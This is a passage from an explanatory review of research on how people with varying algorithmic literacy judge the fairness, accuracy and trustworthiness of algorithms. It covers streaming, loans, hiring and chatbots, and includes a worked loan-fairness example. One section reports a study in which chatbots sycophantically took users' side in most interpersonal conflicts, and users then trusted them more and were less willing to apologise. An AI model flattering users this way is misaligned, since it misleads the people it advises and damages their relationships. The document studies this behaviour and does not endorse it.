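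A structural equation model can correct for guesses that vary from one question to the next, because they show up as disagreement between a person's answers, but it cannot correct for one guess repeated throughout. Someone who guesses 5 on every fairness question looks the same as someone with a firm opinion. People who think a service is fair often think it is accurate as well, so when guesswork hides part of the effect of fairness, the estimate for performance may include some of that effect.

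People who care about fairness but can only guess at it need information about the service. Indifferent users would need a different remedy, because they may ignore that information.

#### Opinions of fairness and fairness itself

In these models, "fairness" means how fair users think a service is. A streaming service that treated some filmmakers badly could still get high ratings if it hid this well, or low ratings if it published its mistakes. A strong link between fairness and trust therefore shows that people trust services they believe to be fair, but not that they can recognise unfair treatment.

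The wording of the questions can make the answers even harder to interpret. One of the three fairness statements in *Role of Algorithm Awareness in Privacy Decision-Making Process* is that the data and analysis "should be accurate and correct". Accuracy is also part of performance, so someone who cares only about good recommendations might agree strongly, and her answer would count toward fairness. The word "should" is also a problem, because a person who thinks a platform's data are full of errors can still agree that they ought to be accurate, and may agree more strongly the more the errors bother her.

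The explainability statements in the same questionnaire have a different weakness, in that they closely resemble a self-rating of literacy. Respondents say whether they find algorithmic platforms comprehensible and whether they understand how personalisation works internally, so their answers are as much about themselves as about the platform. Explainability scores would therefore probably correlate with self-rated literacy regardless of what explanations the platform gave.

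Self-ratings also reflect confidence, as Karin's did. People who choose high numbers on any questionnaire will report high literacy, fairness and trust, which strengthens the correlations among the three even if knowledge has no effect on trust. Gagrčin and colleagues recommend that researchers combine subjective and factual aspects of literacy, which would help separate what people know from how confident they are.

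#### Which way the arrow points

A survey taken at one time measures opinions together, so the researcher has to assume which one influences the other. In Shin's account, fairness leads to trust, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone who has enjoyed a streaming service for years may trust it without ever having thought about whether it is fair. When she reaches a survey question about fairness, she may reason that a service she trusts must be fair, and give it a 6.

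Researchers often cannot tell from the statistics whether a chain runs from fairness to trust to satisfaction or in the opposite direction, because both versions predict the same pattern of correlations. Even when one model fits the data well, another may fit just as well. Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people several times, or by changing how fair a service is and measuring whether trust changes too.

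Satisfaction may also lead to literacy. A person who likes a service will probably use it more, and so may learn more about how it works. If so, teaching people about algorithms might not give them the attitudes that literate users have.

The final outcomes in models of this kind also tend to be attitudes or intentions, which may not match what people do. In the May 2025 survey of young Americans, those who knew more about algorithms worried more about filter bubbles, feeds that mostly show people views they already share, but were less likely to engage with opposing views on social media. Someone who says that unfairness would lower her trust in a platform may likewise keep using it as before.

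#### Asking about fairness puts it on people's minds

The claim about users with low algorithmic literacy is partly about whether they think to ask if an algorithm is fair. A survey that presents Netflix viewers with statements about discrimination and due process makes them think about fairness, whether or not they would have done so on their own.

This prompting probably makes people with low literacy look more interested in fairness than they usually are. If so, surveys understate the difference between groups, and the real pattern could be closer to the claim than the coefficients suggest. But prompting could also exaggerate the difference, because literate people may recognise that an informed person ought to take a question about bias seriously, and adjust their other answers to match.

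Researchers could reduce the problem by starting with an open question, such as what people like and dislike about the service, and counting how many bring up fairness unprompted. They could also ask half the sample about trust before fairness and see whether the link between the two weakens.

#### Low stakes and different audiences

People who care mostly about performance are also easy to find among streaming users. A bad Netflix recommendation wastes a viewer's evening, while unfair treatment of filmmakers mainly harms people she will never meet. She may understand recommendation algorithms well and still care most about whether she likes the films. Someone refused a loan has much more reason to think about fairness, and might do so however little she knows about algorithms. Results from entertainment therefore cannot be assumed to apply to lending or hiring. Gagrčin and colleagues call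 for research on literacy in specific tasks and domains, which would help here.

People in different literacy groups also tend to differ in age and education, as they did in Norway, and either could affect what they expect from a streaming service. A multiple-group comparison shows only that the groups differ, not that literacy causes the difference.

Shin's international comparisons suggest that culture also affects how people judge algorithms. *A cross-national study on the perception of algorithm news* (2021) compared how people in the United States and South Korea experienced algorithm-driven news, including its fairness and accountability. *The effects of cultural dimensions on algorithmic news* (2022) compared users of news chatbots in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and concluded that acceptance has a cultural dimension. If culture shapes these judgments, a study that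 finds two groups weighing fairness differently needs to rule out cultural differences before attributing the result to a gap in knowledge.

### Later studies and conflicting results

Other researchers have since taken up literacy on streaming platforms. Liu, Mohd Faris De Costa and colleagues (2024), in *The moderating effect of algorithm literacy on Over-The-Top platform adoption*, added it to a widely used theory of why people adopt technology, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. The theory combines eight earlier ones and explains people's intentions by four things:

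- whether they expect a technology to be useful (performance expectancy)
- whether they expect it to be easy to use
- whether people around them think they should use it
- whether they have the equipment and support they need

Liu and colleagues study how literacy changes the links between these four factors and the intention to use OTT platforms. A study of this design could show that performance expectancy matters more to people with low literacy, which bears on the first proposition. It cannot test the second proposition, because fairness is not one of the four factors, and even a strong effect of performance would not show that fairness has a weak effect.

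More recently, *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency* reported an experiment with 240 participants that used a fictitious short-video platform instead of ratings of existing services. It found that the effects of explanations and user controls depended on each other and on participants' literacy.

Two studies of automated decisions are harder to reconcile with the claim. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), people with higher AI literacy rated the decisions as fairer and more trustworthy. The correlations with literacy were 0.35 for procedural fairness (whether the procedure is just), 0.52 for informational fairness (whether people get adequate information about the decision) and 0.48 for trustworthiness. If people with low literacy tend to assume that the output is right, one would expect them to trust the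 decisions more, not less.

The study had only 58 participants, so these figures are imprecise. The true correlation between literacy and procedural fairness, for example, could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.56. The answers about fairness and trust may also overlap, since procedural fairness correlated more strongly with trustworthiness (0.78) than with informational fairness (0.47). People may base their trust on fairness, as Shin proposes, or they may rate a system highly on both because they have a good overall impression of it.

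*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) avoids some of the problems of surveys because the researchers themselves changed how the algorithm behaved. They varied whether participants received a favourable decision and whether the error rates participants saw were biased between groups of people. They also varied how much they told participants about the algorithm and whether they described it as using machine learning or fixed rules. The researchers could therefore compare participants' opinions of fairness with a difference in bias that they had created.

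People rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than whether the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups. To a user, a favourable decision is close to good performance, so the result gives some support to the idea that people judge algorithms by what they get out of them. But the effect held for participants in general, whereas the claim here is about users who know little about algorithms. The effect was stronger among less educated participants, which fits that claim better, although education is only a rough stand-in for algorithmic literacy.

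Participants with low computer literacy also rated the algorithm as less fair than others did. The study of 58 people found the same pattern, and both results go against the idea that people who know little assume the best. The researchers measured computer literacy with eight questions about skills, familiarity and knowledge, and added three new questions about algorithms. They put everyone who scored 5 or less on a seven-point scale into the low group. The median score was 5, so at least half of the participants counted as having low literacy, including some who scored above the middle of the scale.

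Neither study shows how heavily people with low literacy weigh fairness. Someone who rates an algorithm's fairness at 3 instead of 5 thinks it is less fair, but her trust in it might depend heavily on fairness or hardly at all. The claim is about that weight, which is the 0.4 or 0.1 that multiplies her rating in the invented equations.

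## Why people believe that algorithms are right

The third proposition is that people with low algorithmic literacy assume an algorithm's output is right. Both experiments on automated decisions described above are evidence against this, because participants who knew less were more doubtful. Yet in other research, large majorities accept what algorithms tell them, even about medical diagnoses and loans. People who cannot see how an algorithm works have to base their confidence on something else, such as a general belief about machines, a low opinion of the people who would otherwise decide, or respect for the institution that uses the software.

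### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, has done much of the work on the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine's output is objective and accurate. When a user sees a cue that she is dealing with a machine, such as a robot icon or the words "generated by AI", it brings to mind a belief she already holds about machines in general, and she applies that belief to the output.

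Suppose that Karin, a bookkeeper, opens a pension forecast marked "calculated automatically". She knows from work that computers rarely make arithmetic mistakes, so she believes the forecast is right. But the forecast also depends on a guess about how much she will earn over the next nine years. If that guess is wrong, the forecast can be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

For *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people booked flights in an experiment. They gave out their card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. Sundar explained in an article from Penn State that the kind of agent made a difference only to people who believed in the machine heuristic, meaning that they already thought well of machines. Sundar suggested that they may think so because machines don't gossip or plan to steal card numbers. But the people who run the machines might, and they could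 exploit this trust to collect personal information.

The experiment was about security, and a person can trust a machine with her card number without thinking it gives good advice. A later paper with almost the same title, *Machine heuristic* (2024), comes closer to the third proposition. It presents a seven-item scale of how strongly someone holds the belief, and identifies six sets of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

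Two of these are not really compliments, so people who think of machines this way don't admire everything about them. "Fair" matters most for the claim about low literacy. People who already associate machines with fairness may never ask whether an algorithm is fair, because they assume it is. In a survey they would look like people who don't care about fairness, even though they might be very upset to learn that the algorithm was biased.

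### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

Psychologists who study automation describe a related belief called the "perfect automation schema", the expectation that machines, unlike people, will make almost no mistakes. English courts have long made a milder assumption, presuming that a computer was working correctly unless someone shows otherwise.

In three experiments reported in *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe, 2002), nearly 275 students looked for a target in images with help from an aid. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but when they had to decide, they were more likely to disregard good advice from an automated aid than from a human. Dzindolet and colleagues reasoned that people who expect a machine to make no errors notice and remember the ones it makes, and so underrate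 it. The same expectation can therefore make people trust a machine too much before they have used it and too little afterwards.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice in place of checking other evidence. It is a form of reliance, a behavior that can occur without any firm belief that the machine is right. It usually develops while a system is working well. An operator checks the system's advice against her own instruments, finds that they agree, and after a few hundred agreements checks less often, so she may miss a mistake when the system makes one.

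Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at monitoring than people with it, because those who had the computer made two kinds of error:

- Errors of omission. They missed events that the computer failed to point out.
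- Errors of commission. They did what the computer recommended even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made the first kind of error. Everyone in the flight task had been trained and had the correct readings on the screen, so those who made errors lacked the habit of checking them. This weakens the fourth proposition, that people accept an algorithm's output because they lack knowledge, at least for people who work with a machine all day.

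### When the alternative is a person

People usually judge an algorithm against whoever would otherwise do the job. If two loan officers have each asked a woman whether she planned to have children and then turned her down, she may welcome a decision by software. She can do so without believing that the software is accurate, as long as she expects it to be better than a third loan officer.

*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (2024) found this pattern in content moderation, which means deciding which posts a platform should remove. Users who distrusted other people tended to think better of machines. Their fear of AI, political ideology and skill with technology also helped predict whether they viewed machines positively or negatively. A negative view is a shortcut too, because someone who thinks "a machine can't understand a joke" has judged the moderation software without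 examining it.

Surveys that ask only whether people trust algorithms can therefore confuse the belief that an algorithm's output is right with the belief that it is probably wrong less often than a human's would be. Only the first belief fits the third proposition. The second may even come from a strong interest in fairness, as it does for the woman who has had enough of loan officers.

### AI authority in India

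In the most detailed study of people who accept algorithmic decisions, *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459 in India. They chose India partly because most earlier research had taken place where people were sceptical of AI, and they wanted to study a place where people aspire to it.

In Kapania and colleagues' survey, 79.2% of respondents accepted decisions made by AI. Even for medical diagnosis, loans and hiring, where a mistake could harm someone's health or income, 73% did. The researchers call this "AI authority", meaning power over people's actions that does not depend on evidence of what the system can do.

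They describe four attitudes that go with this authority. A hypothetical shopkeeper named Meena, who applies for a loan through an app on her phone, could show all of them:

- Faith. Meena assumes that the app assesses borrowers correctly, although she has seen no evidence of how well it does so.
- Forgiveness. The app misreads her income, and she gives it another chance because she expects it to improve.
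- Self-blame. The app rejects her, and she concludes that she must have filled in the form badly.
- Gratitude. The app finally lends her money at a high rate of interest, and she is thankful to have been considered at all.

Forgiveness and self-blame do the most to protect Meena's faith in the app. If she excuses the app for a bad result or blames herself, she no longer counts the result as evidence against it, and after five failures she may trust the app as much as she did at the start. Gratitude makes it awkward for her to complain about the interest. Kapania and colleagues warn that people with these attitudes tolerate more errors and are exposed to harm that may be irreversible.

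Kapania and colleagues trace AI authority to institutions and people's past experience of technology, not to the systems' performance. Meena may trust the app because a well-known company offers it, or because an earlier app let her pay suppliers without queuing at a bank. Neither is much evidence that this app judges borrowers correctly. But relying on them isn't foolish, since people who can't test a medicine themselves also go by who approved it and whether earlier medicines worked.

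This explanation fits the fourth proposition badly. If people's confidence comes from institutions, someone could learn a lot about how credit scoring works and still defer to an app that a trusted bank recommends. The study did not compare people with high and low scores on a test of algorithmic knowledge, so it cannot show how much difference knowledge makes. Accepting a decision also doesn't require believing it is right, since a borrower with no other lender may accept an app's decision and privately think it wrong.

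#### India and Britain in 2026

A more recent survey suggests that confidence in AI remains high among affluent Indians. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, interviewed 1,000 of them online for its annual survey on AI. Of these, 80% trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, and 63% fully trusted it to deliver and saw no need to verify its output. Ipsos presents these results under the heading "Trust, but Verify", which fits the second finding poorly.

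More people trusted AI to be unbiased (80%) than fully trusted it without verification (63%). Since these figures add up to 143%, at least 43% of the sample must have held both views. Trusting AI without verification is the more demanding of the two, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that trusting users think only about performance, because these respondents had a favourable opinion of AI's fairness.

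More than 80% of them also said they understood what AI is, though this is a self-rating. Despite their trust, 63% said AI made them anxious, and over 90% wanted organisations to be open about when and how they use it. They were more comfortable with AI in healthcare and finance than in politics or news.

In Britain, only 38% trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). That is less than half the Indian figure. The share of British people who thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, compared with 80% in the Indian sample.

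Part of the gap may come from the Indian sample, which consisted of affluent people who were already online. Poorer Indians might have answered differently. Some of the 62% in Britain may also have had no opinion, rather than expecting discrimination. Even so, a gap this large suggests that belief in algorithms doesn't come from ignorance alone, because affluent Indians who use AI every day are unlikely to know far less about it than the average Briton.

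Opinion also varies with what the algorithm is for. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about two uses of generative AI in law, advising someone on a legal problem and proposing a settlement between two parties. Respondents named a wide variety of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other in some detail. Kieslich and colleagues also cite earlier surveys in Germany and the Netherlands in which people considered AI in the legal system especially risky and mostly disapproved of it.

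### Chatbots that take the user's side

Most of the systems discussed so far give short outputs, such as a score or a yes or no. A chatbot can seem objective in a new way, because it gives reasons and can discuss a user's private life. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister and the chatbot replies in calm, balanced-sounding prose that she was right, she may take this as the judgment of an impartial outsider.

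Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot's verdict flatters the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users too readily. They first measured how common it was in 11 models available in 2025, partly with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had decided that the poster behaved badly in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them on average.

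They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

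After a supportive reply, participants felt more strongly that they were in the right. The difference was about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, one and a half in the second and one in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more. This resembles the earlier finding that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour.

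#### How often users called the chatbot objective

Only 7% of participants' reflections on the flattering AI called it objective, unbiased or neutral, although Cheng and colleagues write that participants frequently described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The figure for the critical AI was 8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both figures come from an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covers the first and third experiments. Participants wrote a short reflection on the AI they had used, and the researchers used a language model to identify these comments.

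Nobody asked participants directly whether the AI was objective, so the 7% is probably a minimum, and many more may have thought so without writing it down. The similarity between the two figures is more informative, because it suggests that flattery didn't affect whether people saw the AI as neutral. In the live chats, neither version deserved to be seen that way, since each had its verdict fixed before the user typed anything. Some users still called it objective, perhaps because of its tone or because it was a machine.

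The belief also seems to affect how people respond to the advice. In the second experiment, the more objective participants thought their adviser was, the more a flattering reply increased their sense of being right and reduced their willingness to make amends. However, the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective. Someone eager to hear that she was right might have called any supportive adviser objective, and been easily persuaded for the same reason.

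#### The same reply with a different label

The second experiment also tested the machine heuristic fairly directly. All the replies came from AI, but the researchers told some of the 801 participants that another person had written them. If people assume that machines are more accurate and objective, the replies should have seemed better when they were labeled as AI.

Participants who thought a person had written a reply rated its quality about 0.6 points higher, and the adviser's integrity about 1.1 points higher, than those who thought an algorithm had written it. They also had more confidence in the adviser's ability and were more willing to come back for advice.

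Participants who thought they were reading an AI's opinion trusted it less, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the reply influenced them. Flattery swayed them about as much as it swayed everyone else. A survey of their attitudes would have found healthy scepticism about AI, but would not have shown that this scepticism failed to protect them.

### When people prefer an algorithm and when they avoid it

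"Algorithm aversion" is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, and "algorithm appreciation" is the reverse. There is good evidence for both, though the findings at first seem to contradict each other.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a series of experiments in which people received the same advice under different labels. In the first, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and could revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had computed the estimate from the guesses of people in an earlier study, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average.

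The researchers measured how far participants moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (first guess − revised guess) / (first guess − advice)

A weight of 0 means a participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose she first guesses 183 pounds, which is 20 pounds above the advice. If she lowers her guess by 9 pounds to 174, her weight on the advice is 9/20, or 0.45. If she lowers it by 6 pounds, the weight is 0.30.

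People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. People also became more confident in their answers after advice from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the positions of songs in the charts, and even when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. They described this last experiment to other researchers, who predicted that people would be averse to the algorithm's advice.

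A weight of 0.45 is well below 1, the weight people would give the output if they assumed it was right. Earlier research suggests that people would do best on average to move halfway toward the advice of even one randomly chosen stranger. This advice came from hundreds of people and was almost exactly correct, so participants in both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely. Algorithm appreciation of this kind means that people discount a machine's advice less than a person's.

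Participants who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm's advice somewhat more weight (a correlation of 0.21), but did not give more weight to advice from people. Relying on the algorithm was therefore not a sign of poor numeracy. Comfort with numbers is different from algorithmic literacy, but the result counts against the idea that people trust algorithms because they are ignorant and in awe of them.

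The table sorts several results by the situation people were in. The results come from Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments and from older studies they review.

| Situation | What people did |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people get advice on an estimate or forecast | Gave it more weight if it came from an algorithm |
| People consider an argument about a logic problem | Agreed more if it came from a computer |
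| People choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own | Showed a weaker preference for the algorithm |
| Professional forecasters get an algorithm's advice | Relied on it less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result |
| People choose books, films or jokes | Relied on friends over recommendation software |
| People imagine being patients who need advice on an operation | Followed a doctor more often than a computer |
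| People have seen the algorithm make mistakes | Usually turned to human judgement |

Some of this variation comes from what people compare the algorithm with. People tend to overrate their own judgement, so they may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but still prefer their own opinion to the algorithm's. When study participants choose between an algorithm and themselves, their self-confidence can therefore look like distrust of machines. Professional forecasters are more confident in their own judgement than most people. People also value a doctor's advice more than a stranger's, so preferring a doctor to an algorithm is weak evidence of what someone thinks of computers.

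People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task. A question about someone's weight has a correct answer, so calculation seems a sensible way to estimate it. Whether a joke is funny depends on the listener, and a friend may know the listener's taste better than software does. People also rely more on algorithms as a task gets harder, according to the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*. That is reasonable if they know their own limits, although a task that is hard for people may be hard for the algorithm too.

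#### What a visible mistake does

The best-known evidence for aversion is *Algorithm aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or on human ones, either their own or another participant's. Those who first watched the algorithm perform, and so saw it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than the human forecasters. They were more forgiving of their own and other people's mistakes.

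Logg and colleagues point out that participants in this study who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than they chose a human, although later authors often cite the study as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. People started with a good opinion of the algorithm, as the machine heuristic predicts, and lowered it once they saw errors, as one would expect if they had been counting on near-perfection.

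Errors do not always have this effect. In an older experiment that Logg and colleagues describe, people kept preferring a computer's arguments about logic problems even after seeing it make mistakes. In India, Kapania and colleagues found people who forgave an AI system's failures or blamed themselves for them.

The difference probably arises because people's confidence had different sources. Participants in the forecasting experiments knew only that they were dealing with an algorithm until they saw its record, so they judged it by that record. Meena trusts the app because of the company behind it and because technology has been useful for years, and a mistake by the app changes neither. Nobody has tested this explanation by showing the same error to people who trust an algorithm for different reasons.

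The forecasting participants also learned the actual outcomes, so they could tell a good forecast from a bad one. Most people who use algorithms do not get this feedback. If the app refuses Meena a loan, she never learns whether she would have repaid it, and the person with the flattering chatbot does not hear her sister's side of the quarrel. They may think well of the algorithm for years because they never recognise its mistakes.

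## Why poor performance is easier for a user to see than unfairness

If YouTube recommends a motor racing video to Karin, the hypothetical bookkeeper, and she finds motor racing dull, she knows at once that the recommendation is bad. But if YouTube recommended gardening channels run by men more often than equally good ones run by women, she would still enjoy her gardening videos. To notice the difference, she would need figures on thousands of channels, and nothing on her screen would prompt her to look for them.

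People with low algorithmic literacy may say little about fairness because they rarely see unfairness, and they might care a good deal about it if they did.

### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on 1,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B. The groups could be men and women, or people from two neighbourhoods. In each group, 250 people would repay the loan and 250 would not. The software decides as follows:

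| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 225 | 205 |
| Would repay, refused | 25 | 45 |
| Would not repay, refused | 225 | 245 |
| Would not repay, accepted | 25 | 5 |

The software is right about 450 people in group A (225 + 225) and 450 in group B (205 + 245), so its accuracy is 90% in both. But among applicants who would repay, it refuses 25 of 250 in group A (10%) and 45 of 250 in group B (18%), so those in group B are nearly twice as likely to be refused.

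Nadia belongs to group B. She would have repaid, but the bank refuses her. Even if she is certain that she would have repaid, she has learned only that the software makes mistakes, which it does in both groups. Her refusal is weak evidence that it makes more of them in hers. Suppose she began by thinking it equally likely that the software refuses 10% or 18% of good applicants like her. After the refusal, she should put the chance of the higher figure at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10), or about 64%. But a good applicant in group A who began with the same suspicion and was also refused would arrive at 64% too, even though the true figure for his group is 10%. The 205 good applicants in group B who get their loans have even less reason to suspect unfairness.

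Asking around may not show Nadia the gap. Suppose she finds 20 people in each group who would have repaid. On average, the software will have refused 2 of those in group A and 3.6 in group B. But about three times in ten, her group A sample will contain at least as many refusals as her group B sample. The gap becomes fairly clear only when she compares all 250 applicants in each group who would have repaid. If the software refused both groups at the same rate, a gap this wide would appear about once in a hundred times.

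She would also have to know which people would have repaid. Even the bank doesn't know this about the people it refuses, because it never lends to them. It does know whether the people it accepts repay, but applicants don't have those records. In group A, 25 of the 250 accepted applicants fail to repay (10%), compared with 5 of the 210 in group B (about 2%). A bank that noticed this difference would have reason to suspect it was holding group B to a stricter standard.

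Users of ride-hailing and food delivery apps have also struggled to tell whether the apps treated them equitably, because the platforms hid so much of how they worked, according to research cited in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025).

### Where the difference is smaller

Poor performance isn't always easy to see either. Nadia can see whether she got the loan, but she can't tell whether the software is accurate or fair. Job applicants, too, can see only whether the decision favours them. The contrast between performance and fairness is therefore clearest for films, music and videos, where the user is the best judge of the result.

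Some unfairness is also visible to a single user. Users don't need statistics to object to a search box that suggests insulting words after the name of an ethnic group, or to an unfair rule that a company discloses, such as a higher price for women. But a single user cannot see a difference in rates, like the 10% and 18% in the loan example.

### What people do with figures on bias

If people ignore unfairness only because they cannot see it, showing them figures that reveal it should change their opinion. Wang, Harper and Zhu tested this in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* with 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more.

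Each worker read a description of the algorithm and a table of its error rates by gender, age and race, and had to answer quiz questions about them correctly before going on. Some saw error rates of around 6% for every group. Others saw rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and rates by race ranging from 0.7% for white people to 14.1% for people listed as "other". The workers then entered their ID numbers and were told whether the algorithm had passed or failed them. The researchers had chosen these pass or fail results at random, and told the workers so at the end.

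The workers rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale. Those who failed rated it 1.03 points lower on average than those who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Those who saw the unequal error rates rated it 0.40 points lower than those who saw equal ones (0.18 to 0.62). Both factors affected the ratings, but a worker's own result had about two and a half times as much effect as bias against whole groups.

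Self-interest may not be the only reason failing had such a large effect. A worker who thinks she deserves the qualification and doesn't get it has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. Two of the six statements in the fairness scale were about mistakes and good hiring decisions, so her rating could be partly a judgement of performance. But workers who had expected to fail also rated the algorithm lower if they failed, so surprise at a wrong decision cannot explain the whole effect. One woman over 54 who had seen the unequal rates expected to fail because of them, and wrote that she had "at least 2 disadvantages with this system".

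The comparison also depends on the numbers the researchers chose. They tested only one set of unequal rates, and a wider gap might have lowered the ratings further.

The table had another limitation, which Wang, Harper and Zhu acknowledge. It gave each group's overall error rate without separating mistakes that helped people from mistakes that hurt them. For the loan software, such a table would show 10% for both groups A and B, so the bank would appear to treat them equally. People need separate rates for each kind of mistake to recognise this unfairness, and a company can publish accurate overall error rates that don't reveal it.

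### Computer literacy and education

The workers with low computer literacy rated the algorithm 0.29 points lower on fairness than the others did (0.06 to 0.52), after the researchers controlled for the workers' results, the bias they saw, and their age, gender, race and education. The difference is only about a quarter the size of the effect of failing, but it goes against the idea that people who know little assume an algorithm is fair.

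A more direct test of the second proposition is whether workers with low computer literacy reacted less to the unequal error rates. They reacted slightly more, by 0.03 points, which is far too little to distinguish from chance. But the true difference could plausibly be about half a point in either direction. Since the bias lowered ratings by only 0.40 points, the experiment cannot rule out that the low-literacy group hardly reacted at all.

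Education made more difference. Failing lowered ratings by 1.14 points more among workers without a bachelor's degree than among workers with a degree above a bachelor's, whose ratings barely changed. Wang, Harper and Zhu suggest that education helps people think beyond their own interests. Alternatively, workers with less education may have depended more on the better-paid tasks and so had more to lose. The most educated group had only 70 workers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

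However, the less educated workers did not react detectably less to bias. They seem to have paid more attention to their own results without paying less attention to other people's. This fits the first proposition, that such users put performance first, but not the second.

Other research is mixed on whether people who know more consider algorithms fairer. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies, mostly from Western democracies. In one, people who knew more about programming considered algorithms less fair, while in another, people with more knowledge considered them fairer.

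### Comparing results with a friend

In *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) gave people a simpler comparison than a table of error rates. They asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend got different results from the same technology. For example, a bank's website offered one of them loans at a higher interest rate, or a voice assistant misheard one of them more often.

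People of colour rated the algorithms as less fair, and trusted them less, when they themselves got the worse result than when the friend did. White participants judged the algorithms more harshly when the friend got the worse result. Self-interest could explain the first finding but not the second. A more likely explanation for both is that participants knew which groups usually suffer discrimination and saw the unequal results as another example.

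Nadia's survey of 40 people shows that a single pair of results from real software would prove very little. The participants had to rely on what they already believed about discrimination. People can do this without knowing anything about algorithms, but it can lead them to see bias where there is none, or to miss it where they don't expect it.

### How well people understand measures of fairness

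Computer scientists have proposed many precise definitions of fairness. Several of them require some rate to be the same in every group, and the loan software fails four of them despite being equally accurate in both groups:

| Definition | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants accepted | 50% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity, based on false negatives | Share of good applicants refused | 10% | 18% |
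| Equal opportunity, based on false positives | Share of bad applicants accepted | 10% | 2% |
| Equalized odds | Both of the last two | 10% and 10% | 18% and 2% |

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether ordinary people understand these four definitions. They gave 349 American adults one definition each, presented as a rule that a hiring manager had to follow, with examples and pictures. Participants then answered nine questions about the rule, including whether it always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

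The average score was 53% after the researchers dropped questions that did not fit well with the rest. Most of the original questions had only two possible answers, so this is not far above what people would get by guessing. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school.

The rule about qualified applicants who get no offer was the hardest to understand. Participants scored 11 points lower on it than on demographic parity, and only four of its nine questions were good enough to use. Several wrote that they could not understand why a manager would turn down qualified people. This is the measure that reveals what happened to Nadia, so even if the bank published it, many applicants might not understand it.

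People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those who felt confident that they could apply the rule scored no higher than those who didn't. However, an earlier study of 147 people by the same researchers had found a moderate link between confidence and scores.

Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a rule less well were less likely to dislike it. They worry that serious problems may go uncorrected if the people who understand bias least are also the least likely to protest. But the correlation was very weak (about 0.11) and accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's opinions. The participants were also judging a rule meant to prevent unfairness, so whether they disliked it is weak evidence of whether they would put up with a biased algorithm. Someone may understand demographic parity perfectly and dislike it because she wants the manager to hire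 the best candidates, whatever their sex.

### What people consider fair

People can also have firm opinions on fairness without understanding any of the technical definitions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about hiring and the other about bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that recommended whom to interview or release. The "fair" algorithm treated similar people alike, whatever their group. The "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups, and the "affirmative" one favoured groups that had suffered discrimination. A fourth description left out how the algorithm treated groups.

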